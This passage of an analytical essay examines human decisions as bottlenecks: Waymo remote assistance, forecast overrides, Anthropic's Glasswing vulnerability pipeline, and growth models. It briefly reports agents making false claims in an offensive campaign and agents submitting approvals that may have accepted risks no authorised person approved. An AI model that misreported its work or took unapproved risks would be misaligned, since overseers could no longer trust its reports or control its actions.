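If a machine runs alone for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, N, the number of machines one person can tend, is 57/3 + 1 = 20. The person can help 19 other machines while the first one runs, and the added 1 counts the first machine.

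This works only if the machines need help at different times. If all 20 need it at once and each takes three minutes, the second machine waits three minutes, the third six, and the last 57. The average wait is 28.5 minutes.

Requests usually arrive in a less extreme but still irregular pattern. If running times and interventions both vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, as in the simplest queueing models), a machine waits about nine minutes on average when one person handles 20 machines, and about four and a half minutes when they handle 15. Twenty is therefore the upper limit, and keeping delays short means assigning fewer.

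This queue can't grow forever, unlike the backlog of code reviews described earlier, because a waiting machine doesn't make new requests. But a waiting machine also does no work, and a waiting car may be blocking the road.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large current example. The company said in a letter of February 17, 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person. Roughly half of the staff work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

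When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it contacts a shared pool of human responders, who don't otherwise watch the cars. Whoever is available responds, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Responders may check whether a car is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car remains in control while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

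Waymo says the car can also reject the advice it receives. The person makes a suggestion and the system decides whether to follow it, which reverses the usual arrangement in operations research. The company describes one exception, a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February, nobody had used it outside training. In its letter to the senator, Tesla describes more direct control, in which remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

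Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, disputes Waymo's account of who is in control. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that supplying even one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver, and suggests that a car might count as partly automated for the few tens of seconds when it is asking for help.

One incident gives this objection some support. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the advice but did not. The ability to reject advice is less useful when the system can't tell that the advice is wrong.

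The ratio of 43 cars to one person doesn't show how busy the staff are. If each request took 30 seconds, one person could handle 43 cars under the formula, as long as each car drove for at least 21 minutes between requests. But the senator's office questioned seven companies, and all refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The whole fleet is rarely on the road at once, and the ratio may also have changed. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that by September 2026 Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas and was not disclosing exact fleet sizes.

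On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage led to so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

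SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. If 1,500 cars had requested help at the same moment, and each of the 70 staff reported in February had needed 30 seconds per car, the last car would have waited more than ten minutes, and other cars would have reached more dark signals by then.

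The order of the answers also matters, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law school center that studies the internet and society, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if staff and software treat each car separately.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo still changed the software in response, giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was new, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. Waymo therefore seems to have kept at least some of the requests out of habit. Removing unnecessary requests helps more in a blackout than adding a few staff, because it reduces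 the surge in requests.

### Whether private information justifies overriding

People often defend the right to override by arguing that the person knows things the system doesn't. The field studies give this some support. Merchants did better than the tool on growing products, and planners' larger changes usually went in the right direction.

But planners can override forecasts on other occasions too. At the food manufacturer, they changed 92% of forecasts, and they are unlikely to have had special information about almost every product every month. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept making adjustments even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Showing planners their results may therefore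 not be enough to stop bad overrides.

Requiring planners to give a written reason for each change could help. Suppose they make 100 changes, of which 30 rest on real information and save $500 each, while 70 don't and cost $150 each. The company gains $15,000 and loses $10,500, for a net gain of $4,500. If the requirement deters 50 of the bad changes and five of the good ones, the company gains $12,500 and loses $3,000, and its net gain rises to $9,500. These numbers are invented, but the company could estimate its own by recording what the system had proposed.

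A more serious objection is that the company could give the information to the system. Waymo did this with power outages, Sun and colleagues did it with the packers' likely behavior, and Van Donselaar and colleagues used the store managers' changes to devise a better ordering method. When the same fact matters repeatedly, it makes little sense for people to keep correcting the plan by hand. But few companies would rebuild an ordering system for a fact that matters only once, such as a street fair.

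Agents weaken that reply, because a manager can tell an agent about the street fair in one sentence and leave it to work out how many crates to order. This could help with the overshooting that Fildes and colleagues found, since a manager may know that sales will rise without knowing by how much. The agent could also adjust deliveries and staffing to match, whereas a manager who changes only the order may leave the store with 60 crates and no staff to unpack them. The agent might still give the fact too little weight, so the manager would need to see how the plan had changed.

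Some facts should perhaps stay out of the system. Amazon could record every worker's age and weight, but assigning jobs on that basis would invite complaints of discrimination. A manager who quietly assigns jobs this way isn't obviously behaving better, so someone with private information shouldn't always use it.

Some reasons to override also don't depend on private information. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny. Anyone could see that those prices were wrong. A fixed price limit would have caught them too, but only if somebody had thought to set one. A store owner may also order 60 crates simply because the store is theirs, even if 40 would be better.

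Private information is therefore a good reason to give people a quick way to add facts to a plan, but a weaker reason to let them change any number they like, especially for products with long sales histories. A company that allows such changes in emergencies also needs enough people to make them when many things go wrong at once, as they did in San Francisco.

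## What changes when a human decision is removed

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and people spend one of those hours on decisions such as choosing an approach and approving the result. If agents do the other nine hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.9 hours and the whole job takes 1.9. If they do it a hundred times faster, the job still takes 1.09 hours, because the human decisions still take an hour.

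In general, if people spend H hours on decisions and agents do A hours of other work s times as fast, the job takes

T = H + A/s

Computer engineers call a version of this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

Removing the remaining hour of human work cuts the job from 1.9 hours to 0.9, a saving of 53%. When people did all the work, removing the same hour would have saved only 10%. As agents get faster, people are therefore more tempted to drop a human step, even if it is as useful as before.

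Removing the human decision saves proportionally less time when another step can't be sped up. Suppose half an hour of the nine hours is a test on real equipment that can't be shortened. The job then takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.85 = 2.35 hours with the human hour and 1.35 without it, so dropping that hour makes the job 1.7 times as fast instead of 2.1. When many jobs pass through the same stages, the slowest stage limits the output. If reviewers can handle 20 changes a day and the release team can handle 25, dropping review raises output by at most a quarter, and changes then pile up at the release team.

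Removing a human decision can also create work. If a person spends an hour on the decision and catches a mistake in one job in ten, and each missed mistake later takes ten hours to repair, the average job without that hour takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 hours, so the company saves no time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's vulnerability program shows what happens when one stage speeds up far more than the rest. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects. The model lists candidate flaws, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each one, judges whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report. The project's maintainers then decide what to do about the flaw.

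Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the May counts of reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the other May figures.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 |
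| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (rated high or critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without the firms' check (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Review does limit how many reports get checked, since the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or unlikely to be fixed, but Anthropic says it also lacked the capacity to report many real flaws.

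Patching is a tighter limit on how many flaws get fixed. Between the two dates, reports rose by about 149 a week and known patches by about 23, so the number of reports without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. If the firms had worked twice as fast, maintainers would have received more reports but probably not released many more fixes.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before it publishes details, it was probably missing some patches that came without a public advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day window no longer explains much, because by August 20 it had closed for all 1,596 reports made up to May 22. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for those reports, only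 39% would have been fixed.

A patch doesn't protect anyone until it reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a released version.

Companies patching their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reported in May that users of its product Claude Security had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 700 a week. It attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the tool proposes changes for human review, so people still approve them. But the companies didn't have to hand each flaw to an outsider with other priorities. Anthropic doesn't give the number of companies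 or the severity of the flaws, so the figures don't show how much faster any one team worked.

### Reports without the firms' check

On October 8 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review to projects that opt in. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so for them the firms' review may be the bottleneck.

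curl, a widely used program for transferring data, enrolled in late October. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the email that arrived on November 5 with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg posted them one by one over several days to soften the effect on the team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. Its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

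Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The first figure is close to the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, so a high confirmation rate may be a poor guide to what deserves a maintainer's attention. curl is not a typical sample, though, because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity and curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Penetration testers also reviewed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, and found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*.

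The maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the bugs by November 18, so a determined team could handle one batch like this. But Stenberg says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Skipping the firms left the maintainers to make the decision the firms would have made. Elastic's engineers need 30 to 60 minutes for a typical security report, and at that rate checking 3,225 reports would take about 1,600 to 3,200 hours. Some of the unchecked reports were also duplicates. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but the November dashboard shows 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings, and that it had stopped counting them.

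Without the firms' human check, maintainers get reports sooner but are under less pressure to act on them. Pogorelec reports that unvalidated findings carry no mandatory 90-day deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic validates the finding later.

Some programs have instead filtered more. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) says its own service checked and reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and that 80% of these flaws have since been fixed. The service is tiny and the figures are self-reported, but they suggest that fewer reports can lead to a much higher share of fixes.

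### What critics make of the numbers

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, a period in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Anthropic's own figure is 629. KIberblick traced the difference to two ways of counting: the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 are all reported findings for which maintainers have released a fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 on the second measure in early September. That count later rose by 208, so patching was slow but had not stalled.

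Garrity counted 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is evidence of the downside of waiting. VulnCheck also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are fixing flaws while Anthropic's findings wait. That evidence is weaker, because under Anthropic's definitions a ledger duplicate is a second copy of one of its own findings.

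Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If ratings like these set the order of work without a second opinion, a maintainer may fix the wrong flaws first.

Outsiders can check only part of the record. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, noted that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries about two months after announcing the model's abilities. Publishing unpatched flaws would be reckless, and the ledger includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders confirm later that nobody altered it but doesn't show whether the flaw matters. Both sides also have a commercial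 interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

### Removing the five decisions

People spend little time choosing targets, so letting agents choose would speed up most workflows only slightly. It would mainly increase the number of targets, and checking would become the next bottleneck, as it did when Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects. The errors that checking missed would be correct results that nobody needed. Stenberg says AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, and testing can't rule out such reports because the bugs are real. If choosing a target includes confirming permission, an agent that makes the choice could also act on a system whose owner never agreed.

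For offensive operations, the published evidence is narrow. Anthropic saw the agents' false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign as an obstacle to removing people.

When an agent guesses what an ambiguous request means instead of asking, it can save far more time than a person would spend answering, because it doesn't have to wait for the answer. With the delivery schedule, guessing led to 12 minutes of rework on average, while answering a question took the dispatcher five minutes. If the dispatcher usually doesn't see a question for three hours, guessing finishes the job much sooner. But it still makes more work for the company than asking would, and waiting wastes little of the agent's time if it has other jobs to do. Once the agent stops asking, the time it takes to get a correct result depends on how quickly someone notices a misreading and redoes the work. Many misreadings would go unnoticed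 because the result looks complete.

The curl reports partly reflect this kind of ambiguity, because the scanner used a different definition of "vulnerability" than the maintainers did. OSS Scanner lets maintainers state in advance how to rate severity and which inputs to treat as malicious, and writing this down once takes much less time than correcting 36 reports.

The effect of removing people from verification depends on whether an exact test exists. In the GAMESS conversion, nobody read the new code, so removing the people still involved in checking would save little. The next limit would be computing time or the supply of good criteria, and the errors that pass would be those the test can't detect. Where people have to judge the result, removing them would save much more, because changes at many software firms wait a long time for review. The next limit might then be testing, releases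 or the number of users who want the product.

Removing a human decision also changes which errors people hear about. If Elastic let its agents close security reports on their own, a wrongly accepted report would still reach a developer, who would probably complain, but a wrongly dismissed one would go unnoticed until somebody found the flaw again. Elastic could then see few complaints and overestimate the agents' accuracy.

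If no human had to accept the risk of a change, changes could go out as soon as they were ready. The limit on releases would then be how fast a company can notice and reverse a failure. If a release goes out every ten minutes and a failure takes half an hour to notice, three more releases will have gone out by then, and the team has to work out which release to undo. A less visible error is to take a risk that nobody with authority accepted, as may have happened with some of the approvals that agents submitted at Bashi AI. A standing policy avoids this, but it keeps a human decision in the workflow.

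Removing overrides would hardly speed up a plan that already goes ahead without waiting for a person. It would free the people who monitor the plan, and the override studies suggest that it would often improve results for established products and worsen them for new ones. Performance would then be limited by how quickly new facts reach the system. Some of the resulting errors would look like accurate forecasts. If the supermarket's system doesn't account for the street fair and orders 40 crates of strawberries, the shop may sell out by noon, but the record will show only 40 crates ordered and 40 sold.

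### When the slowest task limits growth

Economists have built a similar idea into models of whole economies. If tasks complement one another, doing more of one is of little use without more of the others, so the tasks that machines can't do come to limit total output.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI research. Let L be the amount of human research labor, α the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task can stand in for another. For σ below 1, even unlimited computing power can't raise research capacity above

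R = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table gives this maximum as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

When σ is close to 0, automating 90% of tasks allows at most a tenfold gain, just as the ten-hour job still takes at least its one human hour. The middle column uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, which may not hold for AI research. Moving from 90% to 99% raises the maximum gain at least tenfold in every column, so the last few human tasks strongly affect the possible gain. If the human share shrinks too slowly, people eventually become the limiting factor and growth slows.

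*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes other models of this kind. In one by Aghion and colleagues, AI could replace people in generating ideas, but the sectors that are hardest to improve would still hold back growth. Jones calls such bottlenecks "weak links". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is the weak link, because its cost, rather than the cost of automation, limits growth. It also cites Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years. The estimate is low because hard tasks often lack an objective measure of success. That reason is still relevant to work that no exact test can settle, though the estimate predates the agents of 2026.

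These models describe decisions that need human judgment better than those that need human authority. In the bound above, tasks pass to machines as AI becomes capable of them, so tasks that the law reserves for people have no obvious place. Verification costs account for judgment that takes time, but a person's permission can be essential even when giving it takes no time.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its definition of a bottleneck from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the supply of that task also does, or unless the value of one more unit of it grows without limit. Approvals are a bottleneck in this sense if each release needs its own, but not if one standing policy can cover any number of releases, even though a person still holds the authority.

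The best argument against these models is that the slow tasks may not stay slow. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, AI eventually automates every bottleneck task in Restrepo's own model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that some physical tasks will remain bottlenecks, but it assumes that such tasks exist. The disagreement is therefore more about which tasks AI will be unable to take over, and for how long, than about the mathematics.

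### A forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. It defines this as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

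Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the forecast, gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and the same calculation gives 1.08 to 2.52. The public version of METR's study omits the specific evidence for its view that growth in computing power can't explain the change.

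Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their fuller model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027.

The forecast treats judgment as a skill that improves along a trend. For example, it extrapolates "research taste", roughly the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, which is a form of target selection. It covers authority in much less detail. A company that preferred AI researchers would still have to decide to use them, and someone would still answer for what the AIs built. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and an August update by the AI Futures Project made its dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore assume that people with the authority to slow development won't use it. The forecasters hope those people will, and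 call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace frontier development.

The strongest objection is that METR measured progress mostly on the work that is easiest to automate. According to 凤凰网, its index combines tests that mostly have clear goals and checkable results. Faster progress on such tests may be weak evidence of progress in deciding which research matters or whether an unexpected result is real. The speed-up formula shows how much the remaining work could limit a lab. If a lab works 1.7 times as fast overall because agents do their share of the work ten times faster, the rest of the work must have taken 54% of the original time. Even infinitely fast agents would then raise the overall speed-up only to about 1.8. Any further gain would require agents to take over some of that 54%, which includes waiting for experiments to run as well as human decisions.

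This is a serious objection to the date, but AI labs can get around it more easily than most organizations. A lab owns its code and computers and, legal duties aside, can change its approval rules without outside permission. In that respect it is closer to the companies that patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks than to the volunteer maintainers with 45 reports from outside. It could quickly drop customary approvals and test which decisions agents can make well. If the remaining decisions do need human judgment, the queue of projects waiting for researchers should grow as the agents speed up. Data on how long projects wait for a researcher's decision would test the forecast more directly than another rise in benchmark scores.
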